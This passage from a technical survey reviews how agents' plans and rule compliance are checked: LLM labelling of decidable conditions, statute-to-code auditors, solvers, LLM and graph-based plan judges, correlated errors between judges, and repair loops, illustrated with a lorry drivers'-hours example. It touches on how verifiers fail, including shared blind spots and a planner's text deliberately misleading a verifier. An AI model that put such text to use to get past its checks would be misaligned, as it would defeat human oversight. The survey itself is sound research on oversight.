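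| | Llama: decidable | Llama: judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: decidable | 39 | 2 | 41 |
| GPT-4o: judgement | 106 | 84 | 190 |
| Total | 145 | 86 | 231 |

The models agree on 39 + 84 = 123 conditions, or 53%. Two labellers assigning each label at random, in the same numbers as the models, would agree on about 42%, so kappa is (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.20. Across the pairs of models, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.50 on the regulatory text and from 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases in the first two rows of the list.

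Llama labeled as decidable nearly everything that GPT-4o did, but it used the label more often. The unequal totals keep kappa down, so the low values don't mean that the models guessed.

How models divide decidable conditions from judgement conditions also depends on the text. On the regulatory text, GPT-4o was the most cautious model and sent 74% of the decidable conditions to a judge. On the lender's rules it was the least cautious and called 71% of the judgement conditions decidable. All four models leaned toward calling conditions decidable on the lender's rules. Rhodes attributes this to the rules' technical appearance. For example, one rule forbids setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Someone has to judge whether the customer really consented, because the agent itself fills in that field, even though the rule looks like one that a database lookup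 could check.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and worked examples, the share of AI Act conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. But of the 71 regulatory conditions on which they newly agreed, the models labelled only 58% correctly, whereas labelling them all decidable would have been correct for 75%.

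### Testing the check instead of trusting the label

Rhodes's alternative, called COVER, uses the models' labels only to propose candidates:

1. Several models label each condition, and those that all of them call decidable go first.
2. A model writes a check for the condition, consisting of named facts to read from the agent's records and a rule that combines them. For Article 7, the fact might be "minutes driven since the last full break" and the rule "no more than 270".
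3. The check has to pass four tests.
   - **Structure.** It must not hand the whole question to the model that reads the facts, as "Is the stopping place suitable?" would.
   - **Groundedness.** The facts must come from records that the agent can't write. The tachograph, the device that records a lorry's driving, qualifies. A box that the agent ticks doesn't.
   - **Sensitivity.** Changing a fact must change the verdict in at least one case.
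   - **Invariance.** The verdict must stay the same when a fixed program rewords the record.
4. Conditions with a check that passes run as code from then on. All the others go to a judge.

Rhodes first tried a simpler test that accepted a check if its verdicts matched those of a language-model judge. But this agreement did not establish whether a condition was decidable, because a check can match a judge that misreads "consent" the same way every time.

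On the lender's 73 rules, COVER improved little on the models' unanimous labels. It admitted 20 conditions, of which 17 were actually decidable (85%), while the unanimous labels alone would have admitted 41, of which 34 were decidable (83%). COVER made fewer mistakes mainly because it admitted fewer conditions, and it fell short of the target Rhodes had set. It also can't detect when a check covers only part of a condition. One of the lender's rules had three clauses, and the check for it tested only one.

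The evidence has other weaknesses. Rhodes is the only author. The "correct" labels for the regulatory text and the lender's rules are stand-ins. A language model assigned the regulatory labels, and the lender's come from the grading method listed for each rule. A person sorted 53 FINRA rules to check the regulatory result. Kappa between the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but in this check all the models were too cautious instead of erring in opposite directions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the only reasoning model Rhodes added was a small open one with 14 billion parameters, which was even less cautious. Current frontier models may do better. COVER was tested on 36 artificial records of completed agent sessions, not on plans.

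That last difference matters for the groundedness test. Before the lorry leaves, the tachograph shows how long the driver has already driven, but the planned break exists only in the plan. A plan verifier can establish that, if the driver takes the break, the trip is lawful, but whether the driver took it has to be checked on the road.

### Turning statutes into code

The other systems in this section apply whole laws, but none of them judged plans. They judged past cases and written texts. *Code-as-Auditor* comes closest to what a plan verifier would need. In this system, by Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, GPT-5 translates each provision of a law into code with three parts:

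| Part | What it would contain for the lorry |
|---|---|
| When the provision applies | A goods vehicle above 3.5 tonnes on a covered route |
| What compliance requires | No more than 4 h 30 of driving since the last full break |
| Effects on other provisions | For Article 12, a suspension of Article 7 when the exception applies |

A model scores the code on five criteria, including logical completeness and valid syntax, and GPT-5 revises it for up to ten rounds. Without this loop, the code didn't run. With more rounds, the code got worse, and by round 14 the score on Korean privacy law had dropped by 16 points. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the loop also can't certify that the code matches the statute's meaning, so the translation errors described in the section on requirements can still get through.

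To judge a case, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers questions about who acted, what they did, when and where, and the code combines the answers. The questions about time helped in one Korean case, where an agency outsourced facial images in June 2020 but did not disclose the arrangement until October 2021. A language model that read the case directly found no breach because the disclosure existed, but the code found one because the law requires the information to be available at any time.

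Kim and colleagues tested the system on cases under the EU AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and on 406 decisions by South Korea's privacy regulator. The first two sets mix court cases, privacy policies and invented scenarios. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of violations found with the share of reported violations that were real. The system scored 90.7 on the AI Act, 61.2 on the GDPR and 55.3 on the Korean law. It beat the five other methods on all three.

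A combined score can hide the errors that matter most in a verifier, but the published figures can be used to roughly separate them from other errors. Here, a false accept is a missed violation, counted per article of the law. The plain model is Qwen2.5-7B without any code.

| Law | Violations missed, Code-as-Auditor | Violations missed, plain model | Real share of reported violations, Code-as-Auditor | Real share of reported violations, plain model |
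|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 16% | 4% | 98% | 30% |
| GDPR | 25% | 27% | 52% | 31% |
| Korean privacy law | 20% | 13% | 42% | 18% |

The code missed more violations than the plain model did on two of the three laws, but it raised far fewer false alarms. That would make a verifier more usable. However, missing a fifth of the violations is too much for a system that approves plans without further review. The Korean cases may also be easier than real work, because the system read GPT-5 summaries of decisions in which the regulator had already picked out the relevant facts.

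Each question can be answered "true", "false" or "absent". Kim and colleagues count an unproven condition as no violation, in line with the burden of proof. This suits a regulator seeking to punish a company for past conduct, but not a verifier checking a plan. If the plan doesn't state who unloads at A, the system could find no proven breach of Article 7 and approve the plan. A verifier should instead treat the question as undecided and ask for the missing fact. It could use the list of absent facts to decide what to ask, although the system can't distinguish a fact that the record omits from one that the model failed to find.

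### Asking a solver

Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, used a solver on 87 cases in which Taiwan's financial regulator had penalised a company. For each case, a language model translated the relevant statutes and the facts into constraints. The solver then went through three steps:

1. It checked that the legal constraints didn't contradict each other.
2. It added the facts and the condition "no penalty". If nothing could satisfy all of these together, the company had broken the law.
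3. It kept the law fixed and searched for the smallest change to the facts that would remove the penalty.

In one case, an insurer's capital was about 111% of its risk capital, which put it in a category with strict duties. The insurer had submitted an improvement plan but hadn't carried it out. The solver proved the breach and proposed a single change, which was for the insurer to carry out the plan.

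Under the published constraints, the proposed change is enough only if the insurer also met two further conditions, one on removing a person and one on approving assets. The facts of the case cover neither, but the system lets the solver choose any value for a missing fact, so the solver could treat both conditions as met.

The same thing would happen with a plan in which the lorry leaves at 08:00 and stands at A for 45 minutes, with nothing about who unloads. The verdict depends on which question the solver receives:

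| Question | Solver's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can this plan be lawful? | Yes, if A's staff unload and the driver rests | The verifier approves it |
| Can this plan be unlawful? | Yes, if the driver unloads | The verifier asks who unloads |

A verifier must check whether the missing facts could make the plan unlawful, and approve the plan only if they could not. Even then, the approval is only as reliable as the match between the constraints and the law.

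The language model wrote correct constraints for 75 of the 87 cases (86.2%) on the first attempt. The errors included omitted clients, fines that should have dropped to zero and constraints that contradicted each other. If the step 2 check found no breach, the system revised the constraints until the check found one, which was possible only because every company in the data had broken the law. A plan verifier can't do this because it doesn't know in advance whether a plan is lawful. Because the data included no lawful cases, the study also can't show how often the method would wrongly reject a lawful plan.

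Hsia and colleagues then compared the solver with a language model working alone. They used 63 cases that could be made lawful by changing some of the facts, and another 24 that they had made impossible by adding contradictions. The language model wrongly classified 50 of the 63 as impossible and 8 of the 24 as possible. The solver scored 100%, but its own answers served as the ground truth. The result therefore shows that the language model is bad at this kind of search, but doesn't establish that the solver had the law right.

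### A language model as legal reviewer

The simplest design gives a language model some legal material and asks for a verdict. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes such an agent for Canada and Quebec, built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Its collection of 13 legal instruments ranges from federal privacy law to the city of Trois-Rivières' planning by-law. The model scores a text from 0 to 1, and the agent flags any text that scores 0.80 or lower or receives no usable score.

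The agent correctly judged all 15 test texts, 10 of which described violations. With so few texts, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 80% to 100%. The paper's intervals for the false-accept and false-reject rates extend up to 28% and 43%, respectively.

The texts were also easy to judge. A language model wrote them as statements by invented governments, and the violations are blatant. One government bans all exports of medicine to a country, including those for civilians. Another threatens cyberattacks unless its neighbour signs a trade agreement within 48 hours. No violating text scored above 0.05 and no compliant one below 0.88, so the test contains nothing as borderline as a driver who is 15 minutes over the limit.

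The law may also have had little effect on these verdicts. The agent divides its 13 instruments into 847 passages, but the model that scores a text receives only a short summary of the three that best match the question "what are the key points of this document?". The summary is the same for every text, whichever passages are relevant to it. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault say they can't attribute any of the result to the summary because they didn't run the agent without it. For the lorry, such a summary would probably leave out the 4 h 30 limit, and the verdict would then depend on what the model had learned in training about drivers' hours.

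## Language models and other trained models as verifiers

A language model is the easiest verifier to set up because it needs no formal specification and can read the order, the plan and the rules in ordinary English. It may also apply common sense that nobody wrote down, such as that staff who go home at 13:30 can't unload a lorry at 13:45. But its verdicts aren't guaranteed. VAL's verdict follows from the files it reads, whereas a language model can misjudge a plan even when it has every relevant fact, so only experiments can show how often it is wrong.

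### What the model reads and how it answers

In the lorry example, the prompt should contain the order, the timetable, B's closing time, the driver's recent hours and the text of Article 7, so the verdict doesn't depend on the model's recall of the law.

The designer also decides whether to show the verifier the planner's reasoning. Suppose the planner has written "A's staff will unload, so the driver can rest". From this, the verifier learns of an assumption that the timetable doesn't show, but it may also conclude that somebody has already settled the matter.

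The model can give one overall verdict or work through a checklist. A checklist for the lorry might ask:

- Does each drive start where the previous step left the lorry?
- Does the lorry reach B before the gate closes?
- Does the driver ever exceed 4 h 30 of driving without a full break?
- Does the plan rely on anyone whose agreement it doesn't mention?

When a verifier checks a plan by answering a list of questions, the answers show why it rejected the plan, and a program can do the arithmetic. But if a plan has to pass every question, each added question makes the verifier more likely to reject a valid plan. If ten questions each wrongly fail 2% of valid plans, independently of one another, the verifier would reject about 18% of valid plans.

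A company can also ask several models to check a plan and require them all to agree before it is approved. An and colleagues applied this rule to policy answers, using three models as judges. The rule helps less when the models make the same mistakes.

### GPT-4 as a judge of plans

In the 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, described in the first section, GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid block-stacking plans and was 61% accurate overall. Its prompt described the possible actions, the starting situation, the goal and the plan, but included no worked example. When VAL checked the plans in the same loop, 88 of the 100 final plans were valid, compared with 55 when GPT-4 checked its own plans.

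*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the test to two puzzles that a short program can check: making 24 from four numbers, and colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. It also used "Mystery Blocksworld", which is block stacking with the familiar words replaced, so that an action called "succumb" might require "pain". The table gives GPT-4's error rates as a verifier, followed by the share of 100 puzzles solved under three arrangements. In the last column, the sound program also reported the first error it found to GPT-4.

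| Puzzle | False accepts | False rejects | Solved, one attempt | Solved, GPT-4 checks itself | Solved, sound program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 10% | 21% | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 7% | 96% | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Block stacking | 19% | 15% | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97% | 4% | 0% | 8% |

Self-checking made the results worse on every puzzle except block stacking. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution and then produced worse ones. Its accuracy as a verifier hides this, since it was right 79.6% of the time on Mystery Blocksworld, but rejecting every solution would have scored 79.4%. On graph colouring it scored 72.4%, below the 76.4% for rejecting every solution.

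Some of GPT-4's verdicts contradicted its own calculations. In a test that used only correct solutions to the numbers puzzle, all of which equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but approved only 79.1%.

The false-accept rate for block stacking is 19% in the 2024 paper, compared with 84% in 2023, which supports the suspicion that the loop inflated the earlier figure. However, the 2024 paper gives GPT-4's accuracy on block stacking as 71.8%, while its own error counts imply 82.4%.

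### GPT-5 and a nearly perfect score

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (October 2025), by Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at JPMorgan, reported a very different result. It used plans from PlanBench, a public set of planning puzzles, and simplified the task to deciding whether a plan is valid. In one setup, the language model judged the plan directly. In the other, it translated the plan into a state diagram and the goal into temporal logic, and a model checker gave the verdict. The language model was given one example translation, and GPT-5 ran at its "low" reasoning setting.

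The false-accept and false-reject rates below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall, and cover only the plans that received a verdict.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Undecided | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 80.37% | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, model checker | 52.06% | 34.61% | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-5, direct verdict | 99.59% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
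| GPT-5, model checker | 95.89% | 6.87% | 0.7% | 7% |

GPT-5's score when checking plans directly amounts to about one false accept and one false reject in roughly 490 plans. Adding a model checker didn't improve on this, because GPT-5 introduced errors when translating the plans for it. Blocking the plans left undecided would widen the gap, since the model-checking route would then refuse about one valid plan in eight. That route also took three times as long as the direct check.

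Ramani and colleagues nevertheless prefer formal verification because a language model's own verdict has no guarantee. But the model checker's guarantee applies only to the translated plan, and they found cases in which GPT-5's translation passed although it did not fully reflect the original. An engineer can still inspect and correct the formal version.

### What short, public puzzles leave out

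Given the JPMorgan result, GPT-4's record is a poor guide to newer models. A model that makes two mistakes in judging nearly 500 plans can clearly follow the effects of actions through a short plan. It is less clear how well this ability carries over to a haulage company's plans.

PlanBench has been public since 2023, so GPT-5's training data may include similar puzzles. GPT-4's scores changed a great deal when only the wording of the block-stacking puzzles changed, which suggests that familiarity can matter. However, Ramani and colleagues mention actions with names such as "Debug" and "Refactor", so at least some of their puzzles don't seem to use the usual wording about blocks.

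The puzzles also include every precondition, effect and starting fact, but real plans rarely come with all this information. A model could score perfectly on PlanBench and still approve the lorry plan without checking who unloads at A, because puzzles of this kind never require it to detect a missing fact.

In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to judge plans of 11 to 100 actions, then tested them on plans of 101 to 200. The models used the transformer architecture, as today's large language models do. How well they judged the longer plans depended on the kind of action those plans contained.

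In a "well-formed" domain, every effect of an action changes something. For example, a driver can lock the doors only if they are unlocked. A model can therefore tell whether the doors are locked after 150 steps by counting the lockings and unlockings. Models trained on such domains remained accurate on the longer plans.

Counting the actions fails if the driver may also lock doors that are already locked. After "lock, lock, unlock" the doors are unlocked, although there are more lock actions than unlock actions. The model has to find the last action that affected the doors, and accuracy fell as such plans grew longer.

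The models did worst on actions whose effects depend on the situation. One test used a puzzle in which pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours between on and off. The models did no better than chance on the longer plans. When Sarrof and colleagues rewrote the puzzle with a separate action for every combination of lights, the models judged all the longer plans correctly.

They also prove that models of this type can learn to judge longer plans in well-formed domains, but cannot learn to do so in some domains of the other two kinds. The proof relies on an idealised account of training. Many standard puzzles are well-formed, including those from 70% of the domains in one 2023 planning competition, so a good score on them may be weak evidence of how a model would perform on the harder kinds.

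These small models had to give their verdict immediately after reading the plan. GPT-5 can work through the steps first, which may avoid the problem, but the JPMorgan study doesn't report how GPT-5's accuracy varied with plan length. There seem to be no comparable published scores for the frontier models of 2026, so a company that wants to use one would have to test it on its own plans.

### Judges for household and robot plans

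Household tasks are closer to ordinary work than block stacking, and nobody supplies a complete list of preconditions. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested language models as verifiers of plans for these tasks. One model, the judge, read a goal, such as making coffee, and a list of actions as text, with no images or simulator. It explained the purpose of each action in turn and marked actions to remove and steps that were missing. A second model then revised the list, for up to five rounds.

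The researchers compared the judges' marks with their own labels for 1,408 actions. This table gives the results of a single pass:

| Judge | Errors missed | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 26% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26% | 15% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 29% |

Every language model beat the fixed rules by a wide margin. With several rounds of revision, Gemini 2.5 missed 11% to 16% of the errors, and at most 4% of its flags were wrong.

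These are rates per error, so they don't directly give the rate of false accepts. If o4-mini misses each error independently with a probability of 20%, it will overlook the only error in a plan 20% of the time, but it will rarely overlook all the errors in a plan that has three. Many of the errors are also harmless, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. The actions came from people performing the tasks in a simulated home, and a planner may make different mistakes.

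The judges tended to miss errors that involved distant steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. They also flagged some correct actions. One plan to set a table listed "pick up plate, place on table" twice, and the judge marked the repetition for removal, although it referred to a different plate. A lorry plan that listed "unload pallets" twice at the same customer could cause the same mistake. Numbering each plate or pallet would prevent it.

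*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the judge a shorter input by checking the plan one action at a time. A language model first translates the task into a temporal logic formula. For each action, a language model then receives the action with up to five actions on either side and decides whether to keep, move or remove it or to add a missing step. The formula only supplies a list of relevant facts for the prompt, and no model checker tests the plan against it.

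The evaluation used household instructions and compared each final plan with a reference plan. The table gives the average number of errors per plan. The strongest baseline prompted the model to reason step by step about neighbouring actions.

| Plans | Missing actions | Extra actions | Ordering errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking, by Llama 3.2 1B | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| After the strongest baseline, on Llama 3.2 1B | 10.38 | 9.35 | 16.80 |
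| After VerifyLLM, on Llama 3.2 1B | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| After VerifyLLM, on Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |

The VerifyLLM paper reports nearly 40% fewer ordering errors than the best baseline. But VerifyLLM ran on Claude for that comparison, while the baselines ran on a model with one billion parameters, so most of the gain probably comes from the better model. On the same small model, VerifyLLM made 10% fewer ordering errors than the baseline but left more actions missing. Removing the temporal logic raised ordering errors with Claude only slightly, from 9.47 to 9.80.

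Even the best plans lacked about ten of the reference actions, although the scoring is harsh. It compares each plan with the reference plan position by position, so one harmless extra step at the beginning can make every later step count as an ordering error. Grigorev and colleagues don't report how often the system approved a bad plan.

The narrow window limits what the system can find. In a delivery round with ten stops, the judge could compare a drive with the steps around it, but it might never have the morning's first drive and the afternoon's last one in the same window, and it would need both to check the daily limit.

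A robot's verifier can also work from images. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes plans for moving objects, another predicts the scene that each plan would produce, and a critic checks the prediction against the instruction. For example, if the instruction is to put the red block to the left of the blue one, the critic rejects any plan whose predicted scene doesn't show that. The proposing model alone was right in 93% of trials, and adding the verifier raised this to 100%.

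The critic depends heavily on the quality of the prediction. When the researchers replaced the prediction with one from another system, the critic approved no plan within the permitted number of attempts in 38% of cases, and the robot carried out an unapproved one. The unapproved plans succeeded 67% of the time and the approved ones 59%, so the critic's approval didn't indicate that a plan was more likely to succeed.

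### Checking the links between steps

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GNNVerifier* that language models judge plans poorly because fluent descriptions of the steps mislead them. In their example, a plan produces two images, a poster and a chart, and then passes each to the tool meant for the other. Each step reads well by itself, but the connections between steps are wrong.

Their verifier represents the plan as a graph. Each tool call is a point, and arrows show which calls depend on which. A small neural network passes information along the arrows, so its assessment of one step takes account of the steps before and after it. It uses several kinds of evidence:

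- **Steps:** what the tool does, what the planner wrote about the step, and whether the text fits this tool better than similar ones.
- **Arrows:** whether the output of one tool is a type that the next can accept, how often the two tools follow each other in correct plans, and whether other tools usually come between them.

The network gives the whole plan a score between 0 and 1 and estimates the risk of an error at each step and arrow. If the score is too low, a language model may replace tools at the risky steps or insert new ones at the risky arrows. The system keeps the revised plan only if its score is higher.

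Few collections of faulty plans mark exactly where the errors are, so Hao and colleagues made their own. They took correct plans and swapped a tool for a similar one, deleted steps from the middle, or merged several steps into one. They kept only changes that left the inputs and outputs compatible, so that a simple type check would not catch the errors.

In tests of the verifier on four sets of 500 tasks, GPT-4o wrote and corrected the plans. The table shows the share of final plans that exactly matched the reference when GPT-4o wrote the whole plan at once.

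| Verifier | AI workflows | Multimedia | Everyday services | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 36.8% |
| Language model revises its own plan | 31.2% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% |
| Language model compares steps with the request | 34.0% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 26.5% |
| Program checks which tools can connect | 34.8% | 51.6% | 72.8% | 42.4% |
| Graph verifier | 43.8% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 42.8% |

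The graph verifier performed best on all four sets, but it barely beat the simple program on UltraTool, which has more tools. On everyday services, both language-model reviewers lowered the share of plans that exactly matched the reference by about 25 percentage points. Some of their changes may have been harmless, because this measure counts a good plan as a failure if it differs from the one reference plan. The graph verifier helped less when the planner already used a graph. In that case, it raised the share of matching plans on everyday services only from 78.8% to 79.0%.

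Another test supports the emphasis on connections. When Hao and colleagues kept the information about steps and arrows but stopped the network from passing it along the graph, the AI-workflow score fell to 33.0%, below the score with no verifier. The evidence that wording misleads is weaker. Removing the planner's descriptions and the measure of how well they fit the tools lowered the score from 43.8% to 35.6%, so the text helped the graph verifier.

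The study measures the quality of corrected plans but gives no false-accept rate. The network was trained on up to 3,000 correct plans for each set of tools, and few companies have that many. A network trained this way may distrust a valid plan simply because it is unusual. It learns to recognise the kinds of error that the researchers planted, which don't include anything like a driver being 15 minutes over the limit.

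### When two checkers share a blind spot

If one checker isn't reliable enough, a company might add another and approve only the plans that both accept. Suppose each accepts 10% of invalid plans. If their errors are independent, both accept the same invalid plan 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. In general, for two checkers with the same false-accept rate *f* and a correlation *ρ* between their false accepts,

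share of invalid plans that both accept = *f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*)

A correlation of 0 means that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means that they always make them together. At 0.5, the combined false-accept rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, so the second checker removes 45% of the false accepts instead of the 90% the company expected.

When two checkers' errors are correlated, the second catches fewer additional bad plans, but it also wrongly refuses fewer additional valid ones. If each checker refuses 5% of valid plans, two independent checkers together refuse 9.8% of them, while two with a correlation of 0.5 refuse 7.4%.

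Researchers have measured such correlations between language models that judge other kinds of work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, with stronger correlations among the most accurate models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average of 0.39. Both papers translate the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *k* judges, the usual formula is

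effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten judges with an error correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and nine with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2. In the study with nine judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Requiring a unanimous vote would not have caught any of those 51 errors.

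If correlations of this size applied to two plan verifiers that each accept 10% of invalid plans, both would accept 2.9% of invalid plans at a correlation of 0.21 and 4.5% at 0.39. These figures are only a rough guide because the two studies count errors in both directions and their tasks did not involve plans.

### A different model, or less to read

The planner and the verifier can also make the same mistake. If both count unloading as a break, the verifier will approve an unlawful timetable, however carefully it checks the times.

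Using a model from another company as the verifier has a small measured benefit. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. In a larger set of 349 models, the difference was about 7 points, and sharing an architecture added about 8.

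Accuracy had a stronger effect in the smaller set. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both the planner and the verifier with more accurate models may therefore reduce errors, but the verifier could miss a larger share of those that remain. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a verifier accepts more wrong answers from a stronger model.

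Kim, Garg and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because the judges and those models gave some of the same wrong answers. A plan verifier doesn't usually compare the plan with one of its own, so the effect may be smaller.

Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another type of judge, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with confidence, even when they spent more effort. The paper suggests several causes, including similar training data and unclear criteria, but its results can't distinguish between them. If unclear criteria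 are the cause, adding judges won't help, and the company needs to rewrite the criteria.

A fixed program is more likely than a second language model to fail for different reasons from the first. A running total of driving time can be wrong if someone enters the wrong duration, but a confident description won't sway it. For the lorry, pairing a program that checks the hours and the gate with a language model that looks for missing facts should therefore produce fewer shared errors than using two language models that read the same prompt.

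Hiding the planner's reasoning should also make the verifier more independent, although nobody seems to have measured the gain for plans. In the closest evidence, from Zuzuárregui and Carpin, two agents gave biased answers when they shared more than the number of tasks they had found. Hiding the reasoning would not remove beliefs both models acquired in training. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted most of the invalid block-stacking plans even though its prompt contained only the puzzle and the plan.

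Removing the planner's explanation can also hide facts that the verifier needs. Without the sentence "A's staff unload", the verifier can't tell whether the driver rests during unloading. The planner could instead list its assumptions separately from its arguments, so that the verifier treats that sentence as a claim to confirm with A. Even a plan without an explanation contains text, and whoever writes that text can use it to deliberately mislead the verifier.

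## What happens after the verdict: repair, retries and human approval

After a verifier rejects a plan, the company can return it to the planner, pass it to a person or abandon the task. This choice affects how many invalid plans the executor eventually carries out, even if the verifier stays the same.

### The repair loop

Kambhampati and colleagues call their framework of a planner and critics LLM-Modulo. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built a version for scheduling tasks, such as planning a trip or finding a time for a meeting. It works like this:

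1. A program writes a prompt containing the task, the relevant facts and examples of the required format.
2. A language model proposes a plan.
3. A format critic checks that a program can read the plan.
4. Other critics each test one kind of constraint, such as whether the flights exist.
5. If any critic objects, a controller combines the objections and sends them to the model with the original prompt and the rejected plan.
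6. The loop stops when every critic approves, or after ten rounds.

For the lorry, the loop might run for three rounds:

| Round | Plan | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave at 08:00, no break | 4 h 45 of driving without a full break |
| 2 | Leave at 08:00, rest for 45 min after unloading at A | Arrival at 14:00, after B's gate closes |
| 3 | Leave at 07:30, same break | None |

Even a complete list of the first plan's faults would not have included the gate problem, because that plan reached B in time and the repair created the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues also allow "constructive" critics, which suggest changes. A critic that proposed both the break and an earlier departure would have saved a round, but it would have had to do part of the planner's work.

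People are deliberately kept out of this loop. Experts help build the critics' models once per domain, and users help complete the specification once per problem. Reviewing every draft would take too much of their time. It could also produce a "Clever Hans" effect, in which a person who knows the right answer steers the model towards it by objecting until it appears. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

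### A bare "no", the first error or all errors

Gundawar and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback for GPT-4o-mini on calendar tasks. When the model was told only that its proposed time didn't work and that it should propose another, it consistently solved fewer tasks than when it received a full list of objections. Sending only the first objection worked about as well as sending them all.

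*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, by contrast, reports that when GPT-4 worked on puzzles with a sound verifier, the amount of feedback often made little difference. The researchers then removed feedback altogether and resent the original prompt until the verifier approved an answer. Most of the improvement remained, so much of it came from having several tries and a reliable filter.

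The tasks may explain the difference. An objection that one person is busy at 10:00 rules out a specific option, whereas learning that two points in a graph share a colour doesn't show which one to change. The lorry example is closer to the calendar task, since an objection about the gate rules out particular arrival times.

Reasons also have to be correct to be useful. In the test on science questions described in the first section, the verifier misidentified the error in most of the wrong answers it rejected, so a planner that followed its explanations would have tried to fix the wrong thing.

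Gundawar and colleagues also tried other changes to the loop:

| Change | Task and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove options that a critic has ruled out | Travel, GPT-4o | 21.1% | 36.1% |
| Remove options that a critic has ruled out | Travel, GPT-4o-mini | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Ask the model to think step by step | Calendar, GPT-4o-mini | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| Ask for several plans each time | Calendar, GPT-4o-mini | 61.6% | 87.4% |

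The half-point gain for GPT-4o-mini on travel is probably noise, because the unmodified loop scored 15.0% in the main experiment and 12.2% in this one. Asking for several plans helped most, but it also gave the critics many more plans to check. If a verifier can make false accepts, each extra plan gives it another chance to accept a bad one.

### The 2024 results and what followed

The best-known figure for LLM-Modulo is an 82% success rate on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle. It comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), which gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan validator VAL. The test used 50 tasks from each of three sets of puzzles, and GPT-4 had failed every task on its first attempt.

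| Puzzle | Solved with feedback | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.7 |
| Parcel logistics | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.3 |
| Block stacking with disguised names | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

The 82% is therefore the share of failures that the loop repaired. GPT-4 solved 34% of the block-stacking tasks on the first attempt, so the overall rate would be about 34% + 82% × 66% = 88%. This matches a separate experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which 88 of 100 final plans were valid with VAL as the verifier.

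These results also show that some tasks stay hard no matter how often the planner retries. If every retry had a 34% chance of success, 15 retries would leave about 0.2% of the failed tasks unsolved, but the loop left 18% unsolved.

Travel planning was harder. The benchmark has 180 requests for multi-day trips, with a budget and other constraints. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate from 4.4% to 20.6% within ten rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0% to 5%. The later scheduling study got similar results with newer models, 23.9% for GPT-4o and 25.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On trips between European cities, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.4% to 40.0%, but it solved only 6 of the 200 ten-city trips.

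In both travel studies, the critics were the benchmark's own scoring code, so any plan they approved was correct by definition. The results therefore can't show how often a company's critics would approve a bad plan. They do show that the loop finished without a plan for about three quarters of travel requests, even with the best models. Building critics may be easier than it seems, since GPT-4-Turbo wrote working versions of most of them that needed only small corrections.

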